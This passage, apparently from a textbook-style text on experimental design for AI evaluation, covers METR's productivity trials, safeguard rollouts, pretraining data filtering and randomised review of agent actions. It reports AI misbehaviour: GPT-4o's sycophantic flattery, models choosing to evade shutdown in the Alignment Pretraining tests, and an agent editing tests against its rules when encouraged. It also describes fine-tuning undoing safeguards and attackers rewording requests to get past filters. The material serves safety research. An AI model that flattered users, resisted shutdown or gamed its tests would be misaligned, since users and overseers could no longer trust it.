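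Buyse has a point, because an imperfect measure can still be useful. If many past experiments recorded both outcomes, researchers can check whether interventions that improved the intermediate outcome more also improved the final one more. If they did, that is good evidence that the measure will work for a new intervention that works in the same way as the old ones, but much weaker evidence for one that works differently. For example, evidence from tools that block dangerous actions would be little help in judging a training method that might only teach an agent to make mistakes the near-miss detector doesn't pick up.

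### Users liked the update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

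Before the release, OpenAI ran an *A/B test*, a controlled comparison in which some users get a new version of a product and others keep the old one. In these tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers people prefer in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use the product. The results suggested users liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users.

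The comparison may have measured users' approval accurately, but people often like being agreed with, so their approval was a poor measure of whether the model was good for them. Testing the update on more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The training probably made this worse. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so OpenAI was training the model partly to earn the same kind of approval it later used to test the model. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them separately was not enough.

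*Goodhart's law* is the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Korom and colleagues raise the same concern about AI Consult. Ratings by the language model GPT-4.1 showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. One possible reason for the difference is that officers had revised their notes to meet another language model's criteria.

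OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. The new tests should help catch sycophancy. Being willing to delay a release when experienced testers are uneasy may be more valuable, because the next harmful change could be one that nobody has thought to measure.

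## How experiments fail in practice

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the time of assignment. Before that, people can decide which cases enter the experiment. Afterwards, they can ignore their assignment, drop out or affect one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into most of these problems in two experiments on whether AI tools make software developers faster.

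### METR's first study

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

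The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 246 completed tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The raw difference was 34%. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder. Before the assignment, developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Adjusting for these forecasts reduced the difference to 19%.

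Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI was less useful to the developers in their study because those developers knew their code extremely well and worked on very large projects. The researchers did not claim that AI slows developers in general.

### The second study

In August 2025 METR began another study with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and collected data on more than 800 tasks.

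| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI appears to have started saving time, but both later intervals include zero, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the new data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect.

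Some of the problems arose before tasks were assigned. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of the participants METR (2026) surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

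These problems change the population the result describes, but they don't bias the comparison. The submitted tasks were still assigned at random, so −4% is a fair estimate for the tasks the new developers were willing to do either way. It may be a poor estimate for their work as a whole. Suppose all tasks were of similar length, developers held back a fifth of them, and AI would have halved the time for those. If AI cut the time for the rest by 4%, the average saving over all tasks would be about 13%.

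METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. They may not be able to, since developers in the first study got even the direction of the effect wrong. Still, someone is much less likely to be mistaken about a difference between two hours and 20 hours.

The ten developers who returned may also differ from the six who did not, which could explain part of the change from +19% to −18%.

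Other problems arose after assignment, and these do bias the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Some found it hard to say how long an AI task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. If they counted the waiting time as work, AI would look slower than it was. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time might not have involved the same amount of work.

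### METR's alternatives

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Each avoids some of these problems at a price:

| Design | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More developers follow their assignment | More money, and less like ordinary work |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Nobody can hold back tasks | The task may not resemble real work |
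| Assigning developers instead of tasks | Less selection of tasks | More developers decline, and power falls |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | Selection bias |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and can cover many people | People misjudge the effect |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No human participants needed | They don't measure people working with AI |

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered METR's first study.

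The survey also shows why a no-AI group is hard to fill. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. METR adds that experiments with a no-AI group may become more expensive as AI improves, because the same tasks will take longer without AI than with it by a growing margin.

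In autumn 2026 METR studied AI's effect on research inside Anthropic without randomising anything. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. This was a before-and-after comparison, and METR acknowledged that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, because its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

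METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gets around the refusals by giving everyone AI. A developer who would refuse to work without AI might well agree to work with an older model. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment covers only one task and can't show how either model compares with no AI.

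### People who do not follow their assignment

*Non-compliance* occurs when people do not do what the experiment assigned them. Suppose each group has 1,000 tasks, of which 200 take one hour and 800 take three hours. AI cuts the long tasks to 2.4 hours, and developers who are allowed to use it use it only for the long tasks.

- average with AI forbidden: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 hours
- average with AI allowed: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 2.12 hours
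- effect of allowing AI: −0.48 hours

Counting only the tasks for which developers used AI biases the comparison, because it drops the short tasks from the AI group but keeps them in the no-AI group. The tasks counted this way took an average of 2.4 hours, only 0.2 hours less than the no-AI average.

*Analysis by assignment*, which medical researchers call *intention-to-treat* analysis, keeps every case in the group it was randomly assigned to. Here it estimates the effect of allowing AI at −0.48 hours. To estimate the effect of using AI, the analyst can treat the random assignment as an instrument and divide this estimate by the difference between the groups in uptake, the share of tasks done with AI. That gives −0.48 ÷ 0.8 = −0.6 hours, the true saving on a long task. This is the effect on *compliers*, the cases in which the assignment determines whether anyone uses AI.

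Members of the control group may also use AI against instructions, which researchers call *contamination*. If developers secretly used AI for 200 of the long tasks in the no-AI group, that group's average would fall to 2.48 hours and the effect of assignment would shrink to −0.36. Uptake would differ by 60 percentage points, and dividing −0.36 by 0.6 would still give −0.6. Dividing works only if the researchers know how much AI each group used. It also doesn't restore lost statistical power, so with an uptake difference of 60 points, an experiment needs about 2.8 times as many cases (1 ÷ 0.6²) as it would with full compliance.

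METR checked compliance in its first study by watching screen recordings. Developers used no AI in 16.4% of the 44 recordings where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it wasn't, so AI use differed by about 78 percentage points. Adjusting for this by dividing the effect by 0.78, on the logarithmic scale of Becker and colleagues' regression, turns the 19% slowdown into about 25%.

That figure depends on what counts as using AI. The 16.4% leaves out AI autocomplete, which developers used on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks. If autocomplete counts, almost everyone complied and the effect on compliers is close to 20%.

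### Dropout

Dropout can make an intervention seem to change the outcome when it doesn't. Suppose each group has 80 tasks that take two hours and 20 that take ten, with or without AI, for an average of 3.6 hours. Developers with AI finish every task, but those without it give up on half of the long ones. The finished no-AI tasks then average 2.9 hours, so AI seems to slow the work by about 25%. Analysis by assignment can't correct this, because nobody knows how long the abandoned tasks would have taken.

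Similar dropout in both groups is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because people may abandon hard tasks in one group and dull ones in the other. In METR's first study, developers failed to finish seven tasks where AI was not allowed and six where it was. Among developers who finished everything, the slowdown with AI was 21%. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the tasks were too hard. The researchers reviewed these and found no sign that developers dropped them because of whether AI was allowed.

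Another check is to fill in missing data with extreme values. When the first study ended, 27 tasks had not yet had a code review, in which another developer checks the work and may ask for changes. Becker and colleagues first assumed an extra hour of work after review for these tasks in one group and none in the other, then reversed the assumption. The estimated slowdown was 14% under one assumption and 23% under the other, so the missing reviews could not have produced the whole result. This check is much less useful when a lot of data is missing, as with the developer in the second study who finished no tasks without AI and so provided no comparison.

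### When one person's tool affects another's work

Developers in the same company often share reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used difference-in-differences on data from 718 firms and found that AI agents made reviews take longer and that a larger share of code changes needed revision. If developers with AI slow reviews for everyone, their colleagues without AI also wait longer. This is *interference*, an effect of one case's intervention on another case's outcome.

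An invented company shows what this does to an experiment. AI saves each developer two hours of writing per task, but reviews take longer as more people use it:

| Hours per task | Writing | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Half use AI: developers with it | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Half use AI: developers without it | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Everybody uses AI | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the company randomly gives AI to half of its developers, the experiment shows a saving of two hours per task, even though giving it to everybody would save nothing. Interference can also hide a benefit, for instance if developers with AI find a better method and teach it to the others.

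The usual remedy is *cluster randomisation*, which randomly assigns whole groups, such as teams that have their own reviewers. In the example, teams with AI and teams without it would both take 12 hours, correctly showing that AI saves the company no time.

This remedy costs power, as it did in the AI Consult trial, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The formula for the design effect is:

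design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same cluster. With 50 teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 1,000 developers provide as much information as about 345 independent ones. Making each team ten times as large would raise that number only to about 480, far less than adding the same number of developers in new teams of 20 would.

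Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. In the AI Consult trial, where each clinical officer saw about 90 patients, a correlation of just over 0.005 gives the assumed design effect of 1.5.

The developers METR studied did some tasks with AI and others without it, so one task could affect another. A developer might work on a no-AI task while waiting for an agent to finish a different one, which would make the times for both tasks hard to interpret. Becker and colleagues also noted that people who rely on AI might get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it would keep the two ways of working separate, but METR expects even more people to refuse if they have to do all their tasks without AI.

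### A model that changes during the study

A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may update its AI model at any time. Suppose a model makes tasks take 10% longer until an update halfway through the study, and 20% less time afterwards. The study would estimate a time saving of about 5%, which is wrong for both versions.

The comparison becomes biased if the share of tasks assigned to AI changes as well. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take, and tasks average two hours before the update and three hours after it because developers do the easy ones first. If 20% of the earlier tasks and 80% of the later ones are assigned to AI, the averages are 2.8 hours with AI and 2.2 without it, so AI appears to make tasks take 27% longer. Comparing tasks only within each period removes this error.

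*Can AI interview?* (2026) randomly assigned people to be interviewed by an AI system or a human. On the first day, the AI system repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded all four AI-led interviews from that day and revised the system, but kept the four human-led ones. Their conclusions stayed the same when they left out the whole first day or compared interviews only within days. This addresses the concern that dropping interviews from only one group biased the comparison, but the result describes only the revised system. Estimating how often such a system breaks down also requires the four discarded interviews.

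Researchers can avoid the problem by *pinning* the model, which means using one fixed version throughout. But the result may soon be out of date. Developers in METR's first study did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, and Anthropic had released a newer generation of Claude by the time the paper appeared in July.

### Guidelines for these experiments

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects what people can do. The guidelines are based on five principles: the outcome should measure what it claims to measure, the design should show that AI caused the difference, researchers should state where the result applies, the statistics should support the conclusion, and other people should be able to check the work.

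Many of the guidelines address these failures. Researchers should analyse participants by the group they were assigned to and use the effect on compliers as a check, log who uses AI, and track dropout in each group during the study. They should also keep the model version fixed and randomise by cluster where participants might affect one another.

Under one of the stricter guidelines, new claims about AI's effects need a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 70% more cases. METR's first result would not meet it, since its p-value is about 0.03, judging by its confidence interval. That seems reasonable for a surprising finding from 16 people, but a stricter threshold would not have fixed the problems in the second study.

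The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research. It also calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the effect of making AI available. This claim is too strong because random assignment can't show how AI affects people who refuse to take part.

The paper also summarises *RCTs & human uplift studies*, for which Paskov, Hong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such experiments in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The interviewees said that models change quickly, users' starting point keeps shifting, people differ widely in their skill with AI, and it is hard to control who uses AI in real workplaces.

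After a trial run with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) draws a more radical conclusion from such difficulties, that statistical power and formal tests don't make sense for these studies. It argues that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

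Detailed description is useful. METR's recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the results, which helps explain how AI could have slowed them down. But the developers had experienced this themselves and still thought AI had made them faster. METR discovered their mistake only because it had a randomised comparison.

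## Testing a safety measure inside an AI system

If a company adds a safeguard to its AI system and counts half as many incidents the next quarter, the safeguard is only one possible cause of the drop. Other things may also have changed, such as the model, the customers, the usage policies or the software that detects incidents.

Comparing developers has the same weakness. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of its training text and also gave it safety training. If Beam were safer than a rival without the filter, the safety training could be the reason, or the rival's users might make riskier requests.

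### OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, claims that responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. It gives three kinds of evidence:

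| Topic | Fall in poor responses, real use | Fall in poor responses, clinicians' ratings | Good responses on automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

The automated test is good evidence that the update changed the model. Both versions of GPT-5 took the same test, so a change in users can't explain the difference. However, OpenAI used its own detailed guides to good and bad responses both to train the model and to score it. Training on such a guide can raise a model's score more than it improves the model for users, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

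The clinicians provide a partial check, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians' ratings therefore don't measure the effect of the October update.

The figures from real use are the hardest to interpret because other things changed too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a September statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that OpenAI had started testing a system that switches to a different model when a conversation becomes sensitive. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It says poor responses about self-harm fell while it rolled out the new model and additional safeguards, so that figure covers all of these changes together.

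The measured rate of poor responses also depends on which conversations are detected. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 difficult conversations a week and 300 of them contain a poor response, a rate of 30%. If a more sensitive detector adds 1,000 milder conversations, of which 50 contain a poor response, the rate falls to 17.5% even though the model is the same.

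So the model probably did become much better at following OpenAI's guides. The evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement in real use came from the model, or whether fewer users came to harm. OpenAI could have isolated the model's effect on responses by giving the update to a random half of users and keeping the hotlines, reminders and switching system the same for everyone.

### Training a model with and without the measure

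Mill thought it was hard to find two instances alike in every circumstance but one. A developer can come close to creating such a pair by training a model twice with the same design and settings, changing only the safety measure.

Language models learn to predict text during *pretraining* on a very large collection of it, and the developer then shapes their answers in *post-training*. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and *fine-tune* it (train it further on text of their choice). Fine-tuning easily undoes most safeguards added in post-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether removing dangerous material from the pretraining text would be a longer-lasting safeguard.

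They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one of them on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document with two or more terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a second check late in training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. They trained all the models on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). For the filtered models, they repeated some of the remaining documents, because these models would otherwise also have had less training.

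For further comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied *circuit breaking* to the unfiltered model and to filtered ones. This post-training method disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics.

The outcome was how well the model answered questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. In the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

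On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Neither method noticeably reduced general knowledge.

The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with only post-training safeguards did. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't affect the filtered models.

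Filtering had a different weakness. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it, while models with circuit breaking mostly could not. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage, even with both safeguards.

These comparisons are much better evidence about filtering than any comparison between developers. But the models were small by current standards and had not been trained as chatbots, and the test measured knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. A stronger attack might also have succeeded where these failed.

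### How many models make an experiment

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to test whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly. The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on questions that offer an AI assistant a choice between a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as evading shutdown. Some questions came from articles for which the researchers had also written artificial training documents. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers kept these separate from the document writing.

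| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Each figure comes from more than a thousand questions but only one model. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so a second model trained in the same way would score somewhat differently. Asking more questions would measure each model's score more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much scores vary between models trained in the same way. The sample size for judging the effect of a training method is therefore the number of training runs.

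Tice and colleagues did not repeat their training runs, because each took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. They cite evidence that repeated runs tend to give similar results. The fall from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, especially since a fall also appeared on the textbook questions. The rise from 45% to 51% might be due to chance, and no similar rise appeared on the textbook questions. The two studies are also less independent than they look, because Tice and colleagues took their unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining run.

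O'Brien and colleagues had suggested that filtering suppresses precise knowledge but not general tendencies such as toxicity. The fall from 45% to 31% suggests that filtering can affect some tendencies, although adding good examples worked much better.

Later training can change the result. Tice and colleagues gave all four models identical post-training. When the models were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made harmful choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra examples of good behaviour. The model trained on extra text about bad behaviour had done worse than the unfiltered one after pretraining, but it now did better, so an experiment that stopped after pretraining would have ranked those two wrongly.

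Image generators show the same problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes generators trained from scratch on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. Even generators trained on no unsafe pictures produced some unsafe images, and fine-tuning on only safe pictures made unsafe output more common in every group. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the timing of safety data instead of the amount, and found a benefit from introducing it in the first fifth of pretraining.

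### Whether the result holds for larger models

Full-size training runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so researchers often run the comparison at several smaller sizes and look for a trend. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole medical documents from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual medical tokens instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing power. Both effects grew with model size.

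An intervention can have a large effect that doesn't last. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering harmed performance on viral proteins more in the larger models and barely affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and cost at most about $80 in computing time for the largest model.

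Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 if suitable text were available. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the main obstacle, and point out that the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Both may be right, in which case the filter protects mainly against people who lack suitable text.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested an addition to filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents that they had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level:

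| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

With suppression, recovery took about three times as much fine-tuning text in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest, though even two million tokens is a small amount of text. The main comparison includes no model with suppression alone, so it shows what suppression adds to filtering but not what suppression would do without filtering. Glarou and Jaggi averaged each figure over three fine-tuning runs, which accounts for random variation in the attack but not in the pretraining.

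### Randomising the review of single actions

Training experiments suit measures built into a model. Other safeguards act while an agent works, for instance by checking a proposed action before the agent takes it. An agent may propose dozens of actions in one session, so a company needs to know which are worth checking.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomised whether to review each *tool call* an agent proposed, such as looking up a customer or cancelling an order. The software either carried out the call or sent it to a more capable model for review, each with a probability of one half. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or have the agent ask a question. The agent then continued, and the software randomised its next proposal afresh.

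The effect of one review depends on the history so far, h, and on the rule for later reviews, π:

effect of one review = E[Y(review now, then π) − Y(no review now, then π) | h]

Here Y is the outcome of the whole session, so the effect includes everything the agent does differently after the assignment. The history can include only events before the assignment, because comparing only sessions that later went the same way would hide part of the effect.

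A company chooses a policy, not a single review. A policy might be to review every cancellation and nothing else. Its gain is:

gain of a policy = E[Y(follow the policy throughout)] − E[Y(never review)]

The effects of single reviews don't generally add up to this gain. Suppose 20% of tasks contain a mistake that shows up in two successive calls, a review of either call always catches it, and nothing else goes wrong. If the second call isn't reviewed, reviewing the first raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. If the second call has a 50% chance of review, reviewing the first adds only 10 points, because the later review would have caught half of the mistakes anyway. Reviewing both calls adds 20 points compared with reviewing neither, not 40, because both reviews catch the same mistakes.

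Sawarni and colleagues ran 228 customer-service tasks ten times each in a simulated shop called τ-bench Retail, which gave 2,280 randomised runs per agent. For an agent based on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, reviewing calls made success more likely, whether the calls only read data or changed it. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing the ones that fetched account details helped.

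Researchers can also use the same 2,280 runs to predict the gain from untried policies, with a statistical model of how the effect of a review varies with the history. To check these predictions for GPT-5 nano, the researchers ran nine policies directly, 456 times each. The predictions and the direct runs both showed a gain for all nine, and the direct estimate fell within the predicted interval for eight. This is encouraging, but with 456 runs a success rate near 50% is uncertain by almost five percentage points either way, so the check could have missed moderate errors.

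In ToolSandbox, another set of simulated tasks, the agent operates a phone and receives a score for how closely its work meets each task's requirements. Over 3,096 runs with GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call in the time and calculations category raised the score by an average of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls to a tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

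It would be premature for a company to decide to review only the timestamp tool and ignore the rest of the category. Sawarni and colleagues looked at 49 groups of calls, and even if review had no effect on any of them, two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. The timestamp tool's result has a p-value of about 0.02, whereas a standard correction for 49 comparisons requires about 0.001. The researchers recommend using such results to choose candidates for a separate trial, with the comparisons fixed in advance.

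Their only experiment with a safety outcome tested an attack instead of a safeguard. An agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash tried to solve programming problems under a rule against editing the tests. After a failed attempt, it received a randomly chosen note, either neutral or encouraging it to break the rule. The encouragement increased violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1) and by 9.4 points after the fifth (interval 2.9 to 15.9). Agents may be easier to persuade when they are running out of attempts, but the two intervals overlap, so this pattern is less certain than the finding that encouragement increased violations.

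Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that they used relatively small models on tasks that the best models may find easy. A better agent might make fewer mistakes for a reviewer to catch, or subtler ones that the reviewer misses. The researchers also used a language model to simulate the customers. The review experiments measured whether the agent completed its tasks, so they don't show whether review prevents harm.

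### Releasing a safeguard at random

To learn how a safeguard works with real users, a company can release it first to randomly chosen users or organisations. Many companies already release software in stages so that a fault affects few people, and choosing who is in each stage at random takes little extra work. If the model may change during the study, the company should compare groups with and without the safeguard in the same week.

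Randomising by user gives more separate cases, but it can fail when users share accounts. If the safeguard blocks an attacker who then borrows a colleague's unprotected account, incidents fall in one group and rise in the other, so the safeguard appears to work even though it has only moved the harm. Randomising whole organisations largely prevents this but, like any cluster randomisation, needs more data. With 100 sessions per organisation and a correlation of 0.01 between sessions in the same organisation, the monitoring experiment would need about 8,000 sessions in each group instead of 4,000.

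The company will want to check the results as they arrive, in case the safeguard is causing harm or is so useful that everyone should have it. But each check adds another chance of a false positive. If a useless safeguard is tested five times, at evenly spaced points and at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each check brings that probability back to 5%.

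The company should write down this *stopping rule* before it starts. It can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success. For the most serious incidents, it should pause and investigate after the first one, without waiting for statistical significance. If it stops early because of a benefit, the estimated benefit will probably be too high, as significant results from small experiments tend to be.

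The control group raises an ethical problem. Users may not know they are in an experiment. Patients in the streptomycin trial didn't know either, but modern medical trials normally ask for consent. The case for random release is strongest when the company can't protect everyone at once, such as when it has too few reviewers. It could protect its riskiest customers immediately and choose randomly among the rest, but the result would then apply only to that second group.

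To search equally thoroughly for incidents in both groups, the company can run the detection software in both but let the safeguard act in only one. If staff see an alert about a serious incident in the control group and can stop it, they should. The company can decide in advance that any alert above a certain severity leads to action in either group, and use the experiment to measure what the safeguard adds for less serious incidents.

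### Running the same case twice

A company can often test a safeguard by restoring an AI agent's files, instructions and conversation to a saved point, then continuing from there both with the safeguard and without it. A doctor can't test a drug this way, because a patient can't be returned to their state before treatment. The method is called *replay*, and Sawarni and colleagues note that several research teams already use it to diagnose failures in agents.

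Replay can make an experiment much more precise, because each case serves as its own control. The variance of the difference within a pair is:

Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = Var(Y(1)) + Var(Y(0)) − 2 Cov(Y(1), Y(0))

In two separate groups, the outcomes are unrelated and the covariance term is zero. In pairs, the term is positive if cases that go badly without the safeguard also tend to go badly with it. If both outcomes have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the average difference over n pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − r) ÷ n. With a correlation of 0.8, a company needs only a fifth as many cases per condition as it would with separate groups to get the same precision.

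Suppose a company replays 1,000 tasks with and without a filter:

| | Fails with filter | Succeeds with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without filter | 28 | 22 |
| Succeeds without filter | 2 | 948 |

The failure rate falls from 5% to 3%. If these results came from two separate groups of 1,000 tasks, the interval for the reduction would run from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. The paired results give a narrower interval, from 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points.

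A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same task can fail on one run and succeed on the next with nothing changed. Chance may therefore explain some of the 22 tasks that succeeded only with the filter, and one or both of the two that succeeded only without it. The company can find out how often results change by chance by replaying each task twice without the filter. Using the same random numbers with and without the filter helps only until the filter changes something, after which the two runs diverge.

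This randomness also limits how much replay improves precision. In the monitoring example, if each session's risk depends only on whether it is high-risk, replay reduces the variance by only about 2%, for the same reason that blocking on risk saved so few sessions.

Repeating one session many times with and without a safeguard can show how much the safeguard changes the risk in that session. An ordinary medical trial cannot do this for an individual patient. If the session goes wrong in 40 of 200 runs without the safeguard and 20 of 200 with it, the safeguard roughly halves the risk. These runs cannot establish whether it would have prevented the original incident, and they provide little evidence about other sessions.

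Replay works best when the outcome is a single response. In a longer conversation, the user's recorded messages were replies to what the agent originally said, and they may make no sense if a safeguard changes the agent's words. The company then has to simulate the user, as Sawarni and colleagues did. It also needs copies of any databases and a substitute for every outside service, since it can't repeat a real payment in a test. These substitutes may behave differently from the originals, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

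Real users also adapt. Suppose a filter stops 90% of recorded attacks in replay. A real attacker who fails can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the filter stops only 59% (0.9⁵) of attackers who make up to five attempts. A live experiment would include these repeated attempts, but it could still miss a weakness that takes attackers months to find, or one they find only after the safeguard covers everyone and they have more reason to look.

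## What produces a model's evaluation score

Live trials and replays take effort, so people more often judge a model by its score on an evaluation. The model is only one cause of that score. The others include:

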